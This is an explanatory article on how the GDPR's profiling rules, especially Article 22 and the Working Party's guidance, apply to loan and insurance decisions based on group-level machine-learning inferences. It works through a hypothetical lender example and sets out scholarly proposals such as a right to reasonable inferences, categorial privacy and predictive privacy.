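# GDPR profiling rules and decisions about individuals based on group-level machine-learning inferences

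## How a pattern learned from many people becomes a decision about one

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the main European law on the use of information about people. It has applied to companies and most public bodies since 25 May 2018, though a separate directive covers police work on crime. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) describe the GDPR in *The European Union general data protection regulation* as an extension of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were so low.

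The GDPR gives rights mostly to individuals, but many decisions about individuals now rest on statistics about other people. A bank, an employer or a benefits office uses a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past records, to estimate how someone will behave from how similar people behaved. A group-level inference is a statistical statement about people who share certain traits, which an organisation uses to judge someone who has those traits. Lawyers disagree about how far the GDPR applies to such inferences.

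The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. A customer number, a phone's location or an online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and a processor works on the controller's behalf. A lender that chooses to score its applicants is therefore a controller even if it rents the scoring software. The software supplier becomes a controller too if it starts to decide its own purposes for the data.

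### From past records to a refusal

The process starts with records about many people. Sartor (2020), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament, explains that each record usually pairs what an organisation knew about a past case with its outcome. These records are often a by-product of lending or hiring. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written jointly by the EU's data protection regulators, list three kinds of input: data that people supply, data observed about them (such as an app's log of their location) and data already inferred about them (such as an existing credit score). Using inferred data can mean that the same fact enters a model twice. Custers (2018), in *Profiling as inferred data*, gives the example of an insurer that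 buys both income figures and credit scores, when the scores may already depend on income.

Somebody then has to choose what the model should predict. Sartor points out that if the records pair loan applications with the decisions of past loan officers, the model learns to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. If the records pair loans with repayment, the model learns to predict repayment. That is closer to what a lender wants to know, but repayment records exist only for people who got a loan.

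In training, a learning algorithm searches the records for combinations of traits that go with the outcome and stores them as a model, which may be a decision tree, a set of rules or the weights of a neural network. The model also gives an output for combinations that never occurred in the records. In one of Sartor's toy examples, a decision tree learns from a handful of bail rulings. It denies bail for a drug offence by someone with no weapon and no previous record, although the sample contains no such case, because bail was denied in every drug case in the sample. The correlations a model uses need not be causal. According to FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report by a European research network on identity, users of data mining care whether a correlation predicts and have little interest in why.

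Next, the model uses a new person's data to assign them a score, which is a number or category such as an estimated probability of default. The reasoning, in Sartor's notation, is that people with features F1 have a certain likelihood of also having feature F2. This person has F1, so they probably have F2, or are more likely than most to have it. The model can compute the score without data on whether the applicant has ever missed a payment.

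A score leads to an outcome only through a threshold that people choose. Any threshold treats people just above and just below it differently. In an example from FIDIS, an insurer sends no brochure to anyone who earns less than €5,000 a year, which excludes a person who earns €4,999. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Banks that screen payments for money laundering flag too many innocent customers, but if they relax the profile, they miss more of the guilty. An applicant who crosses the threshold may be refused, charged a higher price or checked more closely by an employee. The Article 29 Working Party distinguishes an online loan that a human grants or refuses with the help of an automated profile from one that an algorithm decides alone. The distinction matters because Article 22 restricts only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

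Machine-learning models are often trained on data from one group of people and used to make predictions about another. Sartor describes an extreme case involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 320,000 American voters took a personality and political test for a few dollars and gave the company access to their Facebook pages. The company also collected the pages of their friends, between 30 and 50 million people. It trained a model on the test-takers' answers and pages, then used it to predict the personality and politics of people who had never taken the test. Lending is a milder case, in which lenders apply models trained on past borrowers' data to new applicants. An applicant's right to see or correct her own data does not let her see or correct theirs.

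### A lender and 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has records of 100,000 past loans. Borrowers defaulted on 4,000 (4%) of them. The lender's model picks out three traits: the applicant has a prepaid phone, moved house recently and applied after midnight. Of the 2,000 past borrowers with all three traits, 240 (12%) defaulted, which is three times the average rate.

The lender refuses anyone with a score above 8%. When 1,000 new people with the three traits apply, each gets a score of 12%, so the lender refuses them all. If they are like the earlier 2,000, about 120 would have defaulted and about 880 would have repaid.

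The lender has made no mistake in its arithmetic. With 2,000 cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about one and a half percentage points either way, so the default rate among such borrowers very probably lies between 10.6% and 13.4%, well above the threshold. The refusals can also make commercial sense. Suppose the lender earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on a default. Lending to people whose default probability is *p* pays, on average, when

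(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

A threshold of 8% suits a lender that loses 11.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. If the lender earns *g* on each good loan, refusing all 1,000 applicants gives up 880*g* in earnings and avoids 1,380*g* in losses from 120 defaults (120 × 11.5*g*). The lender comes out ahead by 500*g*, but 880 people who would have repaid are refused a loan.

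The lender will not find out which 880 would have repaid. Someone who gets no loan leaves no repayment record, so the good payers look the same as the others in the lender's files. Data on a fourth trait, such as a steady salary, might help some of them by splitting the group into a safer part below 8% and a riskier part above it. But unless the traits separate payers from defaulters perfectly, some people who would have repaid will still end up above the line.

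### True of the group, not of each member

The 12% default rate is what Vedder (1997), in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy*, calls a non-distributive property, meaning that it is true of the group as a whole but not of every member. Having a prepaid phone, by contrast, is distributive, because everyone in the group has one. No borrower defaults at a rate of 12%, since each either repays or does not. Vedder objects that organisations judge people by properties which "in a way, they do not even exhibit in reality".

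The FIDIS report later distinguished distributive from non-distributive properties more precisely. A 30% chance of dying before the age of 30 is distributive if every member of the group has that chance, and non-distributive if 30% is only the group's average. In the report's example, someone cannot get life insurance because of the health risks of their postcode, although their own risk is plainly lower.

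Each of the 1,000 applicants may have a 12% risk of default, or 120 may be bound to default and 880 bound to repay. The lender can't tell which from its records, and its figures and policy would be the same either way. But the applicants would have different grounds for complaint. The score is correct for every applicant in the first case and for none in the second, where the lender has refused loans to 880 people who posed no risk.

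The 1,000 applicants also form an algorithmic group, a set of people whom a model puts together because their data are similar. Members of such a group usually do not know that they belong to it. Hildebrandt, in *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, distinguishes groups whose members see themselves as a group from the categories that data mining produces, such as people with a raised risk of breast cancer. Vedder notes that the members of such a category have no ties of loyalty and no organisation, so they cannot make decisions together. Often only whoever defined the group can tell who is in it.

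Three yes-or-no traits can sort people into eight of these groups, and twenty can sort them into more than a million. The groups may also be temporary. Hildebrandt observes that advanced systems adjust a profile while applying it, so a person may leave a group without having changed.

### What counts as profiling

The European Union defines profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR as any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The article's examples include analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability and behaviour.

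The Article 29 Working Party breaks this definition into three elements: the processing is automated in some form, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate something personal about someone. The lender's scoring meets all three, because software uses the applicant's phone type, address history and time of application to estimate her reliability as a borrower. Processing can still count as profiling when an employee is involved, and it need not have serious consequences. A shop that sorts its customers by age or gender only to get an overview of its clientele is not profiling them, because it draws no conclusion about any individual customer.

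These guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators still give them weight. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, endorsed them at its first plenary meeting, according to its *Automated decision-making and profiling* page.

It is less clear whether training a model is itself profiling. The Working Party distinguishes three stages (collecting data, analysing them for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual) and expects controllers who profile to comply with the GDPR at each. Sartor reads the legal definition more narrowly, as excluding the mere construction of group profiles. The disagreement changes little for the lender at the training stage, because its 100,000 loan records relate to identifiable borrowers and it needs a legal ground for using them either way. The pattern's status after training, when "12%" is no longer attached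 to anyone's name, matters more.

### The provisions that matter

The duties in Articles 5 and 6 apply from the first record, but Article 22 applies only when there is a decision about someone.

| GDPR provision | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Article 5 | Controllers must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for stated purposes, use no more than they need, and keep them accurate. |
| Article 6 | Every use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. |
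| Article 9 | Controllers may not process special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, unless an exception applies. |
| Articles 13 to 15 | People have a right to know what a controller does with their data and to get a copy; for decisions under Article 22, also to "meaningful information about the logic involved". |
| Article 16 | People can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. |
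| Article 21 | People can object to profiling that rests on a public task or a legitimate interest, and the controller must then stop or show compelling grounds. |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions. |
| Article 35 | Controllers must assess the risks before they start high-risk processing, including extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. |
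| Article 80 | People can mandate a non-profit body to act for them, and a member state may let such bodies act without a mandate. |
| Article 82 | Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. |

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the principles or the rights of data subjects. The maximum fine for a missing risk assessment is half that. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and negotiations continue.

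There are three views on how well these rules fit group-level inference. The first is that individual rights offer enough protection; Hoofnagle and colleagues emphasise the GDPR's rights of correction and its preference for keeping humans in decisions. The second is that the harm falls on groups, and that rights over one's own data do not address it. Vedder warns in *KDD*, an essay on "knowledge discovery in databases", of a tendency to judge people by group characteristics instead of their own merits. The third view is that statistical decisions are legitimate and often more accurate and impartial than human judgement, and that the rules are too strict. The three sides disagree about whether the lender's 12% pattern is personal data, when a score counts as a decision, and how much a rejected applicant can learn about the reasons. They also disagree about whether a prediction can be inaccurate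 if the statistics behind it are sound, what to do when a prepaid phone is a proxy for ethnicity or poverty, and who can act for 1,000 people who do not know that they are a group.

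## The view that individual rights can do the work

A person who is refused a loan may have relevant information that the model lacks. One of the lender's 1,000 applicants may have a prepaid phone and a new address because she has just moved from another country for a well-paid job. If she has a right to explain this to someone who can change the decision, she can use that right without knowing anything about the group in which the model placed her. This is the basic case for dealing with group-level inferences through individual rights.

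Supporters of this approach disagree about whether EU law already gives people the rights they need. Some think the GDPR is enough if courts read it broadly and regulators enforce it. Others think it regulates the data used to produce a score but hardly regulates the resulting conclusion, and they want a new right that would cover it.

### From a French scandal to Article 22

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the rule to a French political scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to combine the state's data on every citizen under a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. The government's first draft banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and barred courts from using even software that only supported a decision. Earlier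 data protection laws, such as the one in the German state of Hesse, had no comparable rule.

A French parliamentary report of 1977 gave the reasons. Its drafters had noticed the use of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would no longer be humane, although they accepted that human judges make mistakes too. They also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a computer would have to interpret the law. Djeffal points out that the drafters were thinking more of a distant future than of systems that existed at the time.

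The European Commission took up the idea when it proposed a data protection directive in 1990. It initially wanted a ban without exceptions, arguing that people lose the ability to influence an institution that judges them solely by their "data shadow". It also expected officials to defer to a computer's output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". The European Parliament added exceptions, along with a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind a harmful decision.

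Article 15 of the 1995 directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that evaluated personal aspects of them and had legal or significant effects. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) argues that each state could either ban such decisions, with exceptions, or allow them until somebody objected. On Bygrave's reading, even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them. Bygrave also gives dignity as a reason for the rule, since in some circumstances being judged by a machine may itself be insulting enough to count as a significant effect.

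Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive in 2018. It explicitly mentions profiling and applies directly in every member state. It also allows an exception for explicit consent, which the Commission had ruled out in the 1990s. Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argue that Article 22 on its face protects people better than Article 15 did.

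The reasons for the rule concern who decides and whether the person has a say, not whether it is right to judge someone by other people's repayment records. A loan officer who conscientiously weighed the 12% default rate and listened to the applicant before refusing her would satisfy all those reasons.

### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22(1), which gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, forbids such decisions from the outset or only lets people object to them. Suppose the lender's software refuses all 1,000 applicants by itself, no exception applies, and 20 of them find out and object. If Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, the lender has to reconsider those 20 refusals and can leave the other 980 as they are. If it is a prohibition, all 1,000 refusals are unlawful. The difference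 is large because people in an algorithmic group usually do not know they are in it.

The Article 29 Working Party interpreted the rule as a prohibition in its guidelines (WP251), published in draft in October 2017 and in final form in February 2018. DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling* reported that the British regulator had led the drafting, and that the DMA, a marketing trade body, promised a "robust" response to rules that would outlaw automated decisions without explicit consent or contractual need.

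The GDPR's wording gives some support to those who argue that Article 22 is not a prohibition. Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on the rights of data subjects, and Article 12 refers to people exercising their rights "under Articles 15 to 22". The Working Party answers that the same chapter also contains duties that controllers must fulfil without being asked, such as informing people. It adds that a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes when automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that otherwise they are not.

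Its best argument comes from the exceptions to Article 22. A controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in. If Article 22 were only a right to object, an objector would get the same thing, so people covered by those two exceptions would have the same protection as everyone else and the exceptions would have no effect.

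The Court of Justice also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. The Commission has since tried to change that reading, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Britain's regulator led the drafting of WP251, but since February 2026 British law has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special category data.

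Even a prohibition on automated decisions relies partly on individuals to protect themselves. A lender may argue that it needs automation to enter into loan contracts. The Working Party accepts such an argument from an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, but not from a controller that could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. If the lender's argument succeeds, a refused applicant can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but she has to know about these rights and use them.

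Under WP251, "similarly significant" effects can also result from group-level inference. In one example, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit based on the behavior of other people who live in the same area and use the same shops, rather than the customer's own repayment history. The Working Party notes that the same technique could help people without a credit history get credit. It recommends that controllers that automate decisions check regularly for discrimination, have high-impact systems independently audited, and provide a link to an appeals process that names a contact and a timescale.

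Both academics and industry criticized the draft. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions in the Article 29 Working Party Draft*, found that it gave "only partial clarity" on whether people have a right to an explanation and on whether significant automated decisions about children are forbidden. They thought the Working Party was more willing to explore new approaches than to resolve conflicts between the GDPR's recitals and its articles.

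### Duties that apply to all profiling

If a loan officer genuinely reviews each score, Article 22 does not apply, but the lender must still obey the rest of the GDPR. People who think the regulation is sufficient rely heavily on these general duties, because those duties cover every profile, however the decision is made.

The lender first needs a legal ground. It might argue that scoring is necessary for the loan contract, but the Working Party interprets "necessary" narrowly. Profiling is not necessary merely because it makes decisions faster or more consistent, or reduces bad debts. Mentioning it in the contract's small print does not make it necessary either. For example, an online shop needs a customer's address to deliver her order, but it does not need a profile of her tastes. The lender could instead rely on consent, but consent is valid only if people understand exactly what they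 are agreeing to, which is difficult when much of the profile consists of inferences they have never seen.

Many controllers therefore turn to legitimate interests. The lender has an interest in avoiding bad loans, but it must also check that the applicant's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. The Working Party tells controllers to consider how detailed the profile is, how much of a person's life it covers, how it affects that person, which safeguards ensure fairness, accuracy and non-discrimination, and whether the profile might later be reused or combined with others. A profile of three traits raises little concern about detail or coverage because it reveals little about anyone, but it does badly on effect because it leads to people being refused loans. The guidelines do not set weights for these factors, so two careful lenders could reach different answers.

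Fairness is a separate requirement. The Working Party's example of a breach is a data broker that sorted consumers into categories such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and sold the lists to financial companies, which offered the people on them payday loans and other expensive credit. The breach is clear because the companies were looking for vulnerable people. The example is less helpful for judging a lender that applies an accurate 12% default rate to everyone alike. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, argues that the meaning of fairness is still so elusive that individuals and regulators have trouble enforcing it, and that lawyers mostly understand it as fair procedure.

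Purpose limitation means that a controller may not collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. In the Working Party's example, an app that uses location data to find nearby restaurants also uses them to identify that someone comes home late and show her advertisements for pizza delivery. This further use may require new consent. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are related, what people could reasonably expect, the kind of data, how the new use affects the people concerned, and what safeguards the controller has adopted.

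One exception in the GDPR could matter a great deal for machine learning. It treats further use of data for "statistical purposes" as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are appropriate safeguards. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, report that legal scholars disagree about whether companies can use this exception for commercial gain. If they can, a lender could train a model on old customer records with few obstacles. However, a recital rules out using the results for decisions about a particular person. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the ordinary rules presumably apply again once someone uses the model on an applicant, but they find it hard to see how a regulator would enforce this distinction.

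Häuselmann raises a more basic difficulty. In unsupervised machine learning, the algorithm looks for patterns without a preset target, so the controller may be unable to state a specific purpose beforehand. Without a specific purpose, the controller cannot carry out the legitimate-interest test either. This objection is strong against a company that searches its customer data for anything that might be useful, but much weaker against credit scoring, where the lender knows from the start that it wants to predict default.

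Data minimisation is a stronger constraint there. A controller must be able to explain why it needs the data it holds, and the Working Party warns against collecting extra data in case it proves useful. Yet the lender could learn that applications made after midnight are associated with default only if it kept the time of every application. Regulators could prevent some discoveries of this kind by applying the principle strictly, but if they let a later discovery justify the earlier collection, the principle would restrain hardly any controller with a good enough model.

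### The right to object

A person who uses the Article 21 right to object to profiling must normally base the objection on their "particular situation". The controller must tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information.

A controller that wants to continue profiling someone who has objected must show compelling grounds. The Working Party considers this test stricter than the one the controller had to pass before it started, so showing that the original balancing exercise was right is not enough. The controller also bears the burden of proof, which lay with the individual under the 1995 directive. The GDPR does not define "compelling", but the Working Party suggests that profiling to predict the spread of a contagious disease might qualify because it benefits society as well as the controller. For direct marketing, there is no balancing, and the company has to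 stop if someone objects.

The right to object is strong as written, and it may be all that a shopper who dislikes targeted advertising needs. It is less useful to a loan applicant. A lender does not have to offer it if the lender can validly rely on a contract, rather than a legitimate interest, as its legal basis for profiling. An objection also stops the profiling without obliging the lender to grant a loan. The applicant needs a better assessment, and a lender that is not allowed to assess her at all will probably turn her down.

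If a data broker compiles a profile and a bank uses it, the person profiled can exercise her rights against both. These include the right to correction, which in the Working Party's view covers the score and the category assigned to her as well as the input data. Regulators can also impose heavy penalties, as in the €825 million fine on Uber that Rijo connects with Article 22. If regulators and courts consistently followed WP251, the GDPR would offer considerably more protection than its text guarantees.

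### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that individual rights protect people enough against inferences. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because almost every right is weaker for them than for data people supply themselves. Controllers must notify people about data collected from them or obtained from someone else, but on this analysis a lender need not tell people about a score it computes itself. The right to take data to another company excludes inferences. The right to correct data works well for a wrong income figure, but "high-risk borrower" is a judgement with no record to check it against. A company's commercial interests may also weigh against a request to delete an inference.

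Proponents of this view blame the Court of Justice more than the GDPR's drafters. In cases about a residence permit file (2014) and an exam script (2017), the Court treated data protection law as a way to check whether an organisation held the right data and used them lawfully. People who disagreed with an evaluation had to use other procedures. An exam candidate could use data protection law to check that no page of his script was missing, but not to dispute the mark.

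This weakens the right to contest an automated decision. To win, a person has to show that the controller broke a rule, and Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that decision-makers cannot violate standards for making decisions if none exist. If her data are correct and the lender had a legal ground for using them, she can succeed only if some other law, such as discrimination law, limits how lenders decide.

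Defenders of the GDPR can point to the fairness principle and to Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that lawyers generally treat the principles in Article 5 as transparency tools, and that controllers define for themselves what is relevant to their purposes. Gioia and Lener (2024), in *The Protection of Individuals Against Privacy-Invasive and Discriminatory Inferences Under European Law*, also found the GDPR's safeguards insufficient, but their account of its gaps relies heavily on Wachter and Mittelstadt and so adds little independent support.

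The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These include inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, as well as predictions and opinions that nobody can easily verify but that organisations use for important decisions. It would make no difference whether a human took part in the decision. Before using such inferences on a large scale, a controller would have to justify three things:

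1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The lender in the example could meet the third requirement quite easily, since its default rate rests on 2,000 past cases. It could also meet the second, since the risk of default plainly matters to a decision about a loan. It would struggle with the first, because it would have to explain why the type of phone an applicant uses, or the hour at which she fills in a form, is a proper reason to refuse her credit. At a minimum, Wachter and Mittelstadt want controllers to disclose what they infer, how far they rely on known proxies for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive links, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness.

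Afterwards, a person could challenge the inference as well as the decision. If the lender wrongly inferred that she rents her home, she could prove that she owns it and expect a correction. If it predicted that she would default within five years, she could offer further information or argue that the data were irrelevant, unreliable or too invasive. The lender would have to engage with her but would not have to change its mind, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve companies' freedom to choose whom they do business with. The prior justification therefore matters most, because applicants and regulators could cite it when challenging the lender.

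Germany had already tried something similar. From 2010, its data protection law required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a prediction solely on someone's address, and if they used it, they had to tell the person and document having done so. These provisions, which are no longer in force, show that a legislature can write such standards. However, they covered one industry and named the suspect trait in advance, whereas a general right would also have to cover traits that nobody has thought of yet.

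### Trade secrets, cost and the choice of judge

Wachter and Mittelstadt anticipate several objections, the most immediate of which is secrecy. The EU's *Trade Secrets Directive* lets companies protect information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps. That may cover customer profiles, algorithms and predictions about creditworthiness. A lender could therefore argue that a full justification would reveal its model to competitors or teach applicants how to game it. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify their choices to regulators or to the people affected. They do not ask for control over models, which they think would ignore legitimate commercial and public interests. A regulator can examine a model without publishing it, and an applicant can learn that her phone counted against her without seeing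 the code. Courts have also become less willing to accept secrecy as a complete answer. Rijo notes a 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice required companies to submit trade secret claims to an authority or a court instead of refusing to reply.

The cost is harder to assess because Wachter and Mittelstadt don't estimate it. Their proposal limits the burden by covering only high-risk inferences and by letting companies experiment before large-scale use. Other scholars argue that the expense of producing an inference should defeat a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that almost any company could say the same, which would make the right meaningless. They also expect both sides to gain from accurate assessments, which is only partly true of the lender. It would gain from finding the 880 applicants who would repay, but it will not spend more on finding them than it can earn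 from their loans.

Somebody then has to decide what is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt concede that it would be odd for data protection authorities to rule on immigration cases or exam marks, for which other procedures exist. But they answer that private companies often judge people without any such procedure, so the Court's restraint leaves a gap in the private sector but not in public administration. They do not want controllers alone to assess the intrusion on privacy, and they suggest that the risk assessments under Article 35 could serve this purpose if outsiders reviewed them. They leave the detailed standards for each sector to further debate. Until a legislature or a regulator sets those standards, neither the lender nor the applicant can know whether a prepaid phone is an acceptable reason for a refusal.

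## The view that the harm falls on groups

Suppose a regulator ruled that a prepaid phone was an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, and the lender then respected every right in the GDPR. Each of the 1,000 applicants would get an honest explanation, and a loan officer would listen to her before deciding. The 12% default rate would still come from other people's repayments, and no applicant would have had a say in whether the lender calculated it. Several philosophers and lawyers conclude that data protection law regulates the wrong relationship, because it governs what an organisation does with a person's own data, while the organisation's power to judge her comes largely from data about other people.

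### Categorial privacy

Vedder developed this argument from a change in Dutch health insurance in the 1990s. The public insurance funds, which covered about 60% of the population, had begun to compete with one another and to run private insurers with largely the same staff. Their files held people's addresses, incomes, employers and medical treatment. Privacy law kept them from using these files for marketing while the files identified anyone, but they could remove the names and compile health profiles of streets, postcodes or workforces. An insurer could then send attractive offers only to streets with good health prospects. It could also turn down applicants for life insurance because of their postcode, or sell the profiles to employers, although Vedder did not know of any insurer that had done either.

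Privacy law stopped applying once the names were removed, yet the residents could suffer as much as if the insurer had read their medical files. Vedder called the unprotected interest "categorial privacy". It concerns information that comes from people's personal lives but, after statistical processing, refers to a group instead of a named person. Such information can hurt the group's members much as personal information would.

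Consent does not protect this interest. If a group member refuses to share her data, the profile still applies to her, and her refusal may make it worse. If 500 of the lender's good payers with the three traits had withheld their records, the lender would have counted 240 defaults among 1,500 borrowers instead of 2,000, and the measured default rate would have been 16% instead of 12%. Everyone with those traits would have looked riskier, including the 500 who refused.

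### What other people's data reveal

Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's *Profiling the European Citizen* (2008), which grew out of the FIDIS research network, turned attention from data to the knowledge organisations extract from it. An organisation does not need to know who someone is if it can match her to a profile. Hildebrandt therefore argued that the law should protect people against profiles as well as misuse of their data.

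When a few people disclose something about themselves, it can become possible to infer the same thing about the many who do not. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) named this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. Their example is Target, an American retailer, which studied the purchases of women who had signed up to its baby registry and used the results to guess which other customers were pregnant.

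The lender's figures show how small the minority can be. Suppose that only 255 of the 2,000 past borrowers with the three traits, a random 13%, had let the lender use their records. The measured default rate would still be about 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points, so the lender could be fairly confident that the true rate was above its 8% threshold. The other 1,745 could have refused without changing the outcome for any new applicant. Refusals have more effect when they are not random. If 87 of the 240 defaulters had withheld their records, the measured rate would have fallen slightly below 8%. But borrowers have no practical way to coordinate this, and a lender can often rely on a legal ground other than consent.

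Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the law overlooks harm to groups because it deals mainly with the "vertical" relation between a person and the organisation that collects her data. Much of the data's value comes from "horizontal" relations among people who share traits, because data about one person help the organisation act on others. Giving individuals more control over their data, or paying them for it, would not change these relations. Viljoen wants public institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate, which could mean forbidding some collection that individuals accept and allowing some that they would refuse.

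Mantelero reached a similar conclusion in *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics* (2016) by comparison with labour, consumer and environmental law, which protect collective interests even when the people concerned do not know one another.

### Predictive privacy

In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) describes predictions about third parties as a distinct privacy problem. An organisation violates predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about someone by comparing her with many other people. She may never have disclosed that information, and if it is a disease risk, she may not know it herself.

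Once enough users of a social media platform have stated that they smoke, the platform can train a model to estimate whether each of its other users smokes. It can then let advertisers use these estimates to choose their audience. The platform can apply such a model to anyone whose online behaviour it can observe, without having to break into a system as hackers do. Re-identifying anonymised records, by comparison, reveals information only about the people in those records.

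This changes what consent means, because if *n* people agree to provide training data, they lower the privacy of another person, T, whom nobody asked. The *n* people have little reason to consider T, since almost none of the harm falls on them. Anonymising their data does not protect T, because the model needs only the link between behaviour and smoking. A promise of anonymity may even make things worse for T by persuading more people to contribute.

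Predictive privacy, unlike group privacy, applies whether or not the model sorts people into groups. The lender's model learned which traits to use by comparing the 2,000 borrowers who had all three with the 98,000 who did not, so data about people outside the group also shaped the score. Predictive privacy also goes further than Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences, because even an accurate and well-justified prediction can violate predictive privacy. The lender is in effect betting on one applicant when it treats what it knows about a population as knowledge about her.

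But a doctor who gives a prognosis also uses other patients' records to make an uncertain prediction about one person. Few people would call that a violation, so the concept must distinguish care from intrusion. Specialists do not agree that accurate predictions about people outside a dataset breach their privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports the views of 13 experts on artificial records that imitate real ones. Eleven agreed that tests for disclosing someone's traits should count only people in the original dataset, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". Engineers who follow this advice could certify a dataset as private even if it is ideal for predicting things about T.

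### Purpose limitation for trained models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) distinguish care from intrusion by purpose. They imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer anonymised voice recordings and medical records for research. The hospital trains a model that detects signs of depression in speech. An insurance company then acquires the model and runs it on calls to its hotline.

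The GDPR applies when the insurer scores a particular caller, but by then it gives her little protection. She can refuse consent only by giving up the insurance. The insurer may build the hospital's model into a larger risk model that never stores or displays a diagnosis, so she may not find out that depression played a part. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that UK Biobank, a British medical research database, has shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

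The GDPR's own purpose limitation does not prevent this, because it ends when the data become anonymous. It also aims to give people control over their own data, and the patients whose data trained the model are not the callers whom the insurer scores. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose two further rules:

1. Organisations may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data.
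2. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why it was originally collected, and must keep to that purpose.

Developers would have to assess in advance what their model could be used for, including uses they do not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, such as screening job applicants, developers would have to register the model in a public database and get a regulator's permission to publish it for anyone to download. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", which lets outsiders send queries to a model without obtaining a copy.

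The case for these rules is strongest in medical research. Patients who volunteer data to improve treatment could reasonably feel betrayed if an insurer used the result against other people with the same illness, and future patients might stop volunteering. Even there, though, the rules might block a crisis hotline from using the hospital's model to recognise callers in danger, because that use could also fall outside the original purpose.

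Purpose limitation for models would do almost nothing for the 1,000 loan applicants, because the lender collected repayment records in order to lend and uses its model to lend. Such limits restrain models that move from one setting to another, but much credit, insurance and benefits scoring stays in the setting where it began. The second rule is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. People wrote the text on the web for countless purposes, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid training on most of it, and a loose reading would permit almost anything.

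No legislature has adopted the proposal. In a 2025 talk at Oxford, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff still described the reuse of models and anonymised training data as outside both the GDPR and the AI Act. Their claim about the GDPR depends partly on whether a trained model itself contains personal data.

### Harms that would survive lawful scoring

The Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), an expert report, lists manipulation, stigmatisation and discrimination as harms that groups suffer collectively. Other writers add exclusion and a loss of bargaining power. If these harms came only from breaches of the GDPR, better enforcement would be enough to deal with them.

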